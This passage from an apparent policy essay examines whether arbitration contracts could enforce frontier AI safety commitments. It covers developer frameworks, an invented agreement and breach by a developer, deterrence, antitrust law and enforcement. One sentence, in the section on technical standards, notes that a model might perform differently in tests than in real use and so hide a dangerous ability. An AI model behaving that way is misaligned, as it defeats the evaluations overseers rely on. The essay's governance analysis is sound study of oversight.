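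Gan leaves foreign rivals out of his model, a serious omission for a limit on speed. If American developers took 69 months over a race they could have finished in 18, as they do under his best common limit, a foreign developer would have more than four years to overtake them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to detect cheating. Companies could not create that system by contract, because they have no power to inspect a foreign data centre whose owner has not agreed to it.

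Audits and safety tests are less exposed to this problem because they take less of a developer's time. A contract requiring them could be worth having even if only a few American companies signed it. Companies that agreed to limit the speed of development would probably insist on a right to leave if an outsider came close to overtaking them. The agreement could at least let a tribunal decide whether that had happened, so that a developer could not leave by announcing that its lead had gone.

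## What would an AI safety commitment have to say for an arbitrator to rule on it?

A repair order in Bangladesh named a building, a defect and a date, so an arbitrator who knew nothing about engineering could rule on whether a brand had required the repair. AI developers more often promise "adequate" or "sufficient" safeguards. An arbitrator would have to work out what such a promise required before deciding whether the developer had kept it.

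Tribunals can sometimes apply vague words. Courts regularly decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care, largely by comparing the surgeon with other surgeons. A tribunal would find it much harder to apply "adequate" to a frontier AI developer, because there are only a handful of developers to compare and their practices change within months.

### Promises as developers have written them

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for plans "to ensure severe risks are adequately mitigated" once a model reaches certain capability levels. A tribunal could decide whether Google DeepMind had written a plan, but it would need experts to judge whether the plan was adequate, and each side could probably find respectable experts to support its position.

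Google DeepMind's earlier wording was more precise. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 of its framework described one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the number and the years, and refers only to "historical rates". A tribunal could have heard evidence on whether progress had doubled under the old wording, but under the new wording it would first have to choose a period for comparison and decide how much acceleration is substantial. The more recent version 3.1 still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

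OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a promise that sounds much firmer. If a model has "Critical" capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A tribunal could probably decide whether development had halted, although the two sides might disagree about whether pausing one kind of training while continuing another counts as halting.

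Deciding when the duty began would be harder. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" such capabilities in its Astra model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. A claimant would argue that this was enough to start the duty. OpenAI could reply that the framework applies to models that have reached the threshold, and that under the framework the company decides whether a model has done so by "holistic judgment".

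OpenAI also controls when the duty ends, because it writes the standard that allows development to resume. The safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do. OpenAI could also change the framework during a dispute. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August, as models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. A contract would need to specify which version applied, perhaps the one in force when the developer began training the model.

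Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines a few definite duties with much looser ones. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months", which a tribunal could check from the publication dates. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This deadline is less definite, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A tribunal could decide whether they had made a decision, and perhaps whether they had done so in good faith, but it could not easily replace their view with its own.

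Developers can write measurable terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes training models without live internet access. OpenAI can also stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An evaluator with access to the system could time the stop. These measures are OpenAI's current practice, and a contract would have to require them before anyone could bring a claim.

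Security is probably the easiest area to write such terms for. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing commitments would score 74% on containment, which includes preventing theft of a model, but only 40% on safeguards for models in use. They suggest that security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice, and that safeguards for models in use have no equivalent tradition.

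A developer might also promise less if it expected a tribunal to enforce its words. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. On that view, a short list of enforceable duties could improve on a safety framework even if it covered fewer dangers.

### An invented agreement

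Suppose five developers sign a three-year contract with a charity that has its own money and directors whom the developers cannot choose or remove. The agreement is invented, as are all its figures. In plain words, it might contain these terms:

1. **Threshold.** An annex describes ten well-defended computer networks built for testing. A model is above the threshold if it breaks into at least three of them without human help.
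2. **Duty.** No developer may use a model above the threshold inside the company until an outside evaluator confirms in writing that the listed safeguards work. "Use" means any work except testing the model or its safeguards.
3. **Safeguards.** The model has no live internet access, and software records everything it does. A person reviews every alarm within an hour. An emergency stop ends the model's output within 60 seconds.
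4. **Fact-finding.** The evaluator can examine the models and their records at any time. It decides whether a model is above the threshold and whether the safeguards work. The arbitrators can reject its findings only for fraud or obvious error.
5. **Cure period.** After a notice from the evaluator, a developer has five days to fix a missing safeguard, and must switch the model off at once. If it does both, the charity cannot file a complaint, but the developer still pays for any days of forbidden use.
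6. **First ruling.** A committee with three members from the developers and three from the charity rules on a complaint within seven days. A member from the accused developer gives up the seat to someone from another developer. If the committee ties or misses the deadline, either side may go to arbitration.
7. **Appeal.** The parties appoint three arbitrators when they sign the contract. These arbitrators decide an appeal afresh within 30 days. They can also order a developer to stop using a model within three days of a request, even before the committee rules.
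8. **Remedy.** A developer that breaks the duty pays $50 million for each day of forbidden use and must then keep the model switched off for the same number of days. Each developer puts $1 billion into escrow at the start.

Without the fifth term's payment for past use, a developer could use a dangerous model until someone noticed, then switch it off and owe nothing. The sixth term addresses the brands' 2017 argument that the unions had nothing to appeal because the committee had tied.

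Now suppose that one of the five, Developer C, breaks the agreement:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2028 | C's new model breaks into four of the ten networks, so it is above the threshold |
| 10 March | The evaluator refuses to confirm the safeguards because the emergency stop takes 140 seconds |
| 13 March | C starts using the model to write code for its next model |
| 15 March | The evaluator finds this in the records and gives notice, which starts the cure period |
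| 20 March | The cure period ends with the model still running and the stop still too slow |
| 21 March | The charity files a complaint and asks the arbitrators for an immediate order |
| 24 March | The arbitrators order C to stop using the model, and it does so that evening, after 12 days of use |
| 28 March | The committee ties, three votes to three |
| 29 March | The charity appeals |
| 7 April | C gets the stop down to 50 seconds, the evaluator confirms the safeguards, and C starts using the model again |
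| 28 April | The arbitrators find a breach, award $600 million, and order C to switch the model off for 12 days |

C argues that writing code was a way of testing the model. The developers' three committee members accept this, perhaps because their own engineers do something similar. The arbitrators reject the argument because the code went into another product. They can decide this from the definition of "use" and the records of where the code went, without expertise in AI.

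C also argues that 140 seconds was safe enough for a model without internet access. That might be true. If the contract had required an "adequate" emergency stop, the two sides could have spent months arguing about it. But the contract sets a limit of 60 seconds, so the arbitrators don't have to decide whether 140 seconds was safe enough.

This makes the ruling quick, but it also means the arbitrators never consider whether C's model was dangerous or whether the annex contained the right safeguards. A developer that could stop its model in 50 seconds would have kept its promise even if the model could do serious damage in ten.

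### Who sets the technical standard?

Article 9 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* required inspectors to work from "internationally recognized workplace safety standards and/or national standards". The drafters could rely on such standards in 2013 because engineers already had codes for columns, wiring and fire exits. AI has no equally settled code for deciding when a model is dangerous or which safeguards are enough.

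Even a simple-looking test, such as breaking into ten networks, can give different results depending on who runs it. A tester with better software tools might get the same model into four networks instead of two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore treats any single test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also considers that a model might perform differently in tests than in real use, which could hide a dangerous ability. C could argue that the evaluator gave the model unrealistic help, and the evaluator could answer that a determined attacker would give it the same help.

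Tests also become obsolete. Once every new model breaks into all ten networks, the test no longer shows which models are much more dangerous than others. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and accepts that they may differ greatly on what makes an argument good.

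Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) discuss the same problem for regulators in *From Principles to Rules*. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators learn more.

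That advice is hard to follow in an arbitration agreement. A regulator can visit a developer every month and gradually explain what a principle means, but a tribunal hears only the disputes that someone brings, and may hear none for years. An agreement that began with principles would therefore need some other body to turn them into rules.

A standing technical body could update the annex every few months. The five developers would not have to renegotiate the contract each time, and none of them could delay a new test by refusing to sign. The body would also choose the test before anyone knew which developer would fail it. Anthropic seems open to something similar. It suggests in its policy that standards organisations or auditors might review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary mechanisms.

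The objection is that this only moves the discretion to the body that sets the test. If the developers chose the body's members, they could get a weak test without breaking the contract. They also employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and they hold most of the evidence about those models. There is a similar concern in Bangladesh, where a brand's duties depend on inspections by the RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners help to run.

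The objection is right that someone still has to use judgement, but it matters who does so and when. OpenAI's leaders would be judging Astra while deciding whether to release it, whereas a technical body would be setting one test for five companies, probably months before most of them had a model to test. The standard would therefore be harder to adjust to suit one company's release date, provided that the developers cannot appoint a majority of the body or cut off its funding.

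The contract would also need a rule for when the body cannot agree on a new test. If the old test stayed in force, developers could benefit from blocking a new one. It might be better to count any model that breaks into all ten networks as above the threshold until the body adopts a harder test, which would give developers a reason to want one. The arbitrators could check whether the body had followed its procedures and whether its members had conflicts of interest, but they should probably not review its choice of test.

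### Seven weeks

In the Accord cases, about 20 months passed between the first notice of arbitration and the planned hearing. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median model to lead its capabilities index held the lead for about seven weeks. At that rate, about twelve models could have taken and lost the lead before the hearing.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because a model can remain dangerous long after a better one appears, and a ruling about one model can affect how a developer treats the next. But if a developer broke a promise to be first, a ruling 20 months later would come too late to prevent the breach.

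Several faster procedures already exist:

| Procedure | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Expedited Arbitration Rules (2021) | Normally one arbitrator | Six months from the arbitrator's appointment, extendable to nine and longer in some cases |
| Emergency arbitrator, International Chamber of Commerce | One temporary arbitrator | Normally 15 days from receiving the file |
| Emergency arbitrator, Stockholm Chamber of Commerce | One temporary arbitrator | Normally five days from receiving the file |
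| Dispute board under the 2017 contracts of FIDIC, the international engineers' federation | One or three standing members | 84 days from receiving the dispute, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Construction adjudication under British law | One adjudicator | 28 days from referral, with limited extensions |

The expedited rules would be a big improvement on 20 months, but six months is still more than three times the median lead.

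An interim order, which requires a party to do something or stop doing it until the tribunal decides the case, can come much sooner. Under the ordinary UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, the claimant generally has to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not adequately repair, that this harm outweighs the harm the order would cause the other side, and that it has a reasonable chance of winning. The main obstacle is that a tribunal has to exist first, and the Accord tribunal took nearly seven months to form. An emergency arbitrator can rule on urgent requests before then. The UNCITRAL rules do not provide for one, so an AI agreement that used them would need to add an emergency arbitrator or appoint its tribunal in advance, as the invented agreement does.

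UNCITRAL's 2024 model clauses on specialised express dispute resolution, which parties can adapt for their own contracts, are closer to what an AI agreement would need. One provides for even faster arbitration than the expedited rules. Another provides for adjudication, in which a neutral person gives a quick decision that the parties must follow even if one later takes the dispute to arbitration. A third lets a tribunal appoint technical advisers to help it understand the evidence.

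The construction industry has used similar methods for decades, because a builder and a client can't stop work for years while they settle a dispute. Under FIDIC's 2017 contracts, the parties appoint a dispute board at the start of a project. The board can visit the site and learn about the work before any dispute arises. The parties must obey its decision immediately, and the decision becomes final if neither objects within 28 days.

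For AI, a standing panel of arbitrators may matter as much as the deadline. Three arbitrators who had followed the developers for a year would not need weeks to learn what an emergency stop is. In the hypothetical case, the award comes only 46 days after C's first forbidden use, which would be impossible if the parties started looking for arbitrators after the breach.

Fast decisions are more likely to be wrong, and an unjustified order could make a developer lose weeks of work. Under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, a claimant that obtains an unjustified interim order may have to pay for the harm the order causes. A charity could not afford that risk against a frontier AI developer, so the contract would have to limit what the charity could owe. The developers would reasonably want something in return, such as an early hearing at which they could ask the arbitrators to lift the order.

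### What would deter a developer?

The second brand in the Accord cases settled for $2.3 million. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If that is right, OpenAI takes in $2.3 million about every 17 minutes.

A payment deters a breach if the amount times the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the developer expects to gain. In the invented agreement, C pays $50 million for each day of forbidden use. If C thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught and losing the arbitration, it expects to pay $25 million a day. That is about 13% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $70 billion a year.

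Such a payment would easily deter a developer that only wanted to save money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on the computing being monitored, this would cost another $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. If the developer faced a payment of $50 million for each day without monitoring, skipping it would save money only if the chance of having to pay were below about 11%.

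A developer trying to win a race could gain far more. Suppose C believes that 12 days of early use would increase its chance of winning a $100 billion market by five percentage points. That increase would be worth $5 billion to C, compared with an expected payment of $300 million. The agreement would have to charge more than $830 million a day to deter C by money alone. Few companies would sign such a contract, and even fewer could leave enough money in escrow to cover the charges.

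This is why the invented agreement also takes away time. C used the model for 12 days when it should not have, so C must go without the model for another 12. The penalty resembles the one in the mathematical model by Han and colleagues, where punishment slows a cheater down. Because the penalty is measured in days, it also becomes more severe as a day's lead becomes more valuable.

The two periods may not be equally valuable, though. Using the old model early may have helped C finish its next one sooner, and switching the old model off in April would not undo that. The arbitrators could order C to delete the code the old model wrote, but by then engineers might have mixed it with other work. The agreement could more simply let the arbitrators delay the next model.

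The daily payment also spares the charity from having to prove a loss, which is useful even where the sum is too small to deter. Like the unions claiming hazard pay, the charity would have no loss of its own when C runs a model without a proper emergency stop. The choice of law affects whether the agreed sum can be enforced in full. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum if its purpose is to punish. Dutch law, which the later versions of the Accord use, allows contractual penalties but lets a court reduce one that is clearly unfair.

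Escrow removes the delay in collecting the money, because a bank already holds it and can pay when the arbitrators make an award. The money should probably not go to the charity, which would then profit from finding breaches, or to the other developers, who sit on the committee. It could fund public AI safety research, with the charity recovering only its costs.

None of these sums would compensate the public for a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $1 billion that C put into escrow would cover less than 1% of that damage. The arbitrators' most valuable power is therefore to order a model switched off before anyone knows whether it would have caused harm, as in the order of 24 March.

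## Would competition law, secrecy and enforcement rules allow it?

Under the hypothetical agreement, five competitors promise not to deploy some of their finished models until an outsider approves the safeguards. Competition authorities are suspicious of such promises because companies that hold back products together can usually charge more for what they do sell. The clothing brands faced less risk under competition law because the Accord did not limit how many clothes they sold or when.

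### Agreements on safety and agreements on pace

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason. But a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause in AI development as a limit on output.

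A court might not accept safety as a defence of the pause. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The engineers' ban covered every project, safe or not, whereas a pause could be limited to models that had failed a test. Felstead thinks a court might also be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market, but a developer's lawyers would have to be willing to advise it to rely on that.

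Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for developers, contrasts two ways to word a deal between competitors. They could agree to "collectively slow capability development", or to invest in safety research together while each sets its own timetable. The joint research deal is much easier to defend under competition law.

The invented agreement falls somewhere in between. It reads like a safety standard, but it delays any model that fails. Its best defence is that it sets no common release date and no limit on computing, so a developer with its safeguards ready loses almost no time. The common limit on computing in Gan's model, which reduces the danger most in his estimates, could not be defended this way and would therefore be the hardest measure to justify to a competition court.

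Setting safety standards can also violate antitrust law. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the vote was not immune from antitrust law. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter from AI Central, warns of a similar danger in AI, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. This danger is another reason to keep developers from controlling the body that chooses the test.

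Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Companies can defend such an agreement if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that the EU fined carmakers for agreeing not to clean their emissions better than the rules required. The 2021 decision fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. AI developers would say they were protecting the public, whereas the carmakers had done the opposite. But the case shows that the European Commission may punish limits on technical development even when the companies have not fixed prices.

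### What American officials have said

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that OpenAI had already spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

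Officials were willing to discuss safety cooperation but unenthusiastic about exempting it from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the big developers wanted protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He said on 17 September that none had asked to meet. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust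 exemption to defense bill*).

People in both parties share this scepticism. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". That is true of a single company's products, but it does not address the developers' main argument that a careful company will lose to less careful competitors.

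Even officials who supported an agreement could not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

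Their evidence includes Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies, which do little to prove an agreement. A signed contract with an arbitration clause would prove one immediately. If a contract delayed a better model by three months and cost each of 50 million subscribers $2 a month in lost value, the loss would be $300 million. American law triples damages in successful antitrust cases, so the developers could owe $900 million.

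### Possible legal routes

| Route | Who would have to act | What developers would gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring pauses at set thresholds | Congress | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Unlikely soon, in Felstead's view |
| An exemption for agreed pauses | Congress | Protection from antitrust claims | Could also protect ordinary collusion |
| A wider National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress | The rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | The act now excludes agreements that restrict output |
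| New guidelines on working with competitors | Justice Department and FTC | A statement of what officials consider lawful | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| A business review letter | Justice Department | An answer about one specific proposal | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | A defence against antitrust claims | Must serve national defence |

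Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can convene companies and let them coordinate, as the federal emergency agency did for medical supplies during the pandemic. An administration that saw uncontrolled AI as a threat to national defence might use the Act for safety talks, but a president who has rejected calls for AI regulation seems unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

Agency guidance is the most realistic route. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026) and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of competition experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The agencies could build on their 2014 cybersecurity statement, which reassured companies that they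 could share technical information about threats. Mondaq cautions that this precedent does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development.

Developers could also make their promises to a charity instead of to each other. Section 1 requires an agreement, and a developer that gives an evaluator access has not necessarily agreed anything with a rival. Felstead considers a pause easier to defend if each developer contracts separately with the same auditor. But American courts can find an agreement between rivals even when each has signed only a separate contract. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us made separate deals with toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another, because each restricted its sales on the understanding that its competitors would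 too.

AI developers want the same assurance. A contract that takes effect only after enough rivals have signed would provide it, but that condition is good evidence of an agreement between rivals. Developers would probably be safest starting with duties that each could accept alone, such as admitting evaluators and timing an emergency stop. They could then ask the Justice Department about any joint terms, and leave limits on the pace of development to legislation.

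### If a developer refuses to obey

Both brands in the Accord cases paid what they had agreed, so no court had to enforce an award. The unions had also asked mainly for money and a declaration, so even a victory would not have tested whether a court would make a company change how it operates.

The New York Convention might not apply to an agreement among American developers, because US law excludes contracts entirely between American citizens (including companies) unless the contract has a reasonable link to another country. OpenAI, Anthropic and an American charity might therefore have to rely on the Federal Arbitration Act, which also gives courts little room to refuse enforcement. The Convention would matter more for a developer with assets abroad. The United States and China both limit the Convention to commercial relationships. A contract about testing products worth billions is probably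 commercial, but the drafters should still say so in the text.

A losing developer could also argue that enforcement would offend public policy, but courts usually interpret this exception narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974), an American company had abandoned a construction project in Egypt when the two countries broke off relations. It argued that enforcing the award would conflict with American foreign policy. A federal appeals court enforced the award because the exception protects a country's basic ideas of justice, not its government's current policy. A developer would therefore probably fail if it argued only that switching off its model would help China, but it would have a much better case if its government had ordered it to keep the model running.

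Competition law would be the more dangerous argument. In *Eco Swiss* (1999), a dispute over Benetton watches arbitrated in the Netherlands, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts must treat Article 101 as a matter of public policy when a party asks them to annul an award. A developer that broke a safety agreement could therefore ask a Dutch court to annul the award against it on the ground that the agreement was an illegal cartel. The brands in the Accord cases do not appear to have tried this. The parties to an AI agreement need to settle the competition question before they sign, because otherwise the developer can raise it after losing the arbitration.

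Orders to do something, or to stop doing it, are harder to enforce than orders to pay. A court can take money from a bank account, but it cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped using a copy of a model in one of its data centres, so it would need the evaluator to keep checking. An American judge can impose heavy fines for disobeying a court order. A German court can impose at most €250,000 for each breach of an order to stop doing something, and a developer with billions in revenue might pay that rather than comply.

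Temporary orders are even harder to enforce abroad, because the Convention covers awards and courts disagree about whether a temporary order counts as one. In the invented case, the order of 24 March to switch off the model might be the hardest to enforce in another country. The contract could partly solve this by allowing a payment to be taken from escrow, without going to court, for each day that a developer ignores such an order.

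A developer could also wait for the agreement to expire. A claim over an earlier breach would normally survive, because arbitration law treats the arbitration clause as separate from the rest of the contract. But the developer would have no new duties, even if it was still using a dangerous model it had trained while the agreement was in force. The contract could prevent this by keeping the duties in force for any model whose training began before the end date. It should also cover the developer's whole corporate group, so that the developer cannot avoid its duties by having a subsidiary that never signed do the training.

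Leaving early would usually be a breach, but Dutch law lets a court change or end a contract if unforeseen circumstances make it unreasonable to hold a party to it. A developer overtaken by a foreign rival would probably make that argument. The argument would be less likely to succeed if the contract specified what should happen in that case.

### Dangerous evidence

To prove a breach, the charity might need records that show how a model broke into a network or which safeguard failed. A competitor would value some of those records, and a criminal could use others. The secrets in the Accord cases were mostly prices and suppliers' names, and disclosing them would not have made factories more dangerous.

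Arbitration institutions can also be hacked. In 2015, during a case between the Philippines and China, hackers planted malicious code on the website of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the Accord cases a year later.

Arbitrators could decide many disputes without seeing the most sensitive material. In the invented case, they needed to know that the emergency stop took 140 seconds and where the model's code went, but they did not need the model or the method used to train it. The evaluator could certify the timing, and the arbitrators could read the records on the developer's premises.

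WIPO's arbitration rules allow a stricter method, in which the tribunal appoints an expert to study a trade secret and report conclusions without showing the secret to the other side or even to the tribunal. The charity could not then challenge the evidence properly, and the expert would in effect decide the point. That might be acceptable for a question about the speed of an emergency stop, but not for a broader one, such as whether a developer had acted in good faith.

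Half the members of the invented agreement's committee come from the developers, and they could learn from a complaint about a rival's unreleased capabilities and launch plans. Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information. The committee could replace these members with people who have no ties to the developers, but it would lose some knowledge of the industry.

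### Could the accused developer stay unnamed?

In 2017 the Accord tribunal kept the two brands' names secret, and outsiders had little chance of guessing them from more than 200 signatories. With only five AI developers, a name might stay secret for just a day. If the charity announced a case against one unnamed developer, the other four would have good reason to deny being the respondent, and their denials would identify the fifth.

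Anonymity would also make published rulings much less useful. A bank choosing an AI supplier and a government deciding where to send inspectors both need to know which company used a model without the promised safeguards. Keeping the whole case secret would prevent people from guessing which company was involved, but then the public would not learn that any developer had broken its promise.

Better reasons for a delay are that an accusation may be wrong and that naming a developer whose safeguards have failed could invite attacks before it has fixed them. The charity could keep a complaint confidential for the few days before the arbitrators' first order, and publish the developer's name with that order. It could withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed the fault. A listed company might have to tell investors sooner.

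### Private judges and public safety

Three arbitrators would rule on matters that could affect millions of people who had no say in choosing them. Those people could not take part in the hearing or appeal the ruling, and courts generally could not correct the arbitrators' factual errors. In most countries, public authorities set the safety rules for aircraft and power stations, and answer to voters for them. It is hard to see why five companies and a charity should set the equivalent rules for AI.

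Settlements add to the objection, because an AI charity might give up a ruling in return for safeguards and money, as the Accord unions did for repairs, and the public would never learn whether the developer had broken its promise. Owen Fiss, an American law professor, made a related complaint about ordinary courts in 1984. He argued that a judge's job is to interpret public values as well as to resolve disputes, and that when the parties settle, the judge does not get to interpret those values.

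A contract could also delay legislation. Dunning and Tompkins list a lower risk of regulation among the reasons oil companies might accept binding arbitration. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* similarly accuses the companies that signed the White House Accord of positioning themselves to benefit if Congress later copies its terms, because they will have written the rules themselves and smaller competitors will have to pay to catch up. Legislators would take a binding agreement more seriously than a voluntary one, so they might be more likely to conclude that they need not act.

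The evaluators' independence is in doubt as well. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Any firm would be reluctant to lose a contract of that size, even if its staff are honest.

Dunning and Tompkins defend private agreements as a way to act when effective regulation is missing or still on its way. For most AI safety promises today, the alternative to an arbitrator is the developer's own management, which has no democratic mandate either. Arbitrators at least hear both sides and give reasons, and their task would be narrow if the contract set exact limits, such as the 60-second emergency stop. But the people who chose those limits would be deciding how much risk the public should accept, and this defence does less to justify their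 role.

The reply also holds only if no good law is likely to pass. Amodei himself calls regulation "the most effective method of pacing", and California can already fine large developers that violate their own safety frameworks. If a contract delayed a strong national law by several years, the public could be worse off than with no contract.

The drafters could reduce that risk. Each duty could end when a law at least as strict took effect, and the developers could promise not to cite the contract as a reason to oppose legislation. Every settlement could include the evaluator's findings, with only the dangerous details removed. These terms would make a contract on testing and safeguards easier to defend as a temporary measure. They would help less with a contract that limited the pace of development, because an agreement between competitors is a poor way to settle the political question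 of how quickly a powerful technology should arrive.
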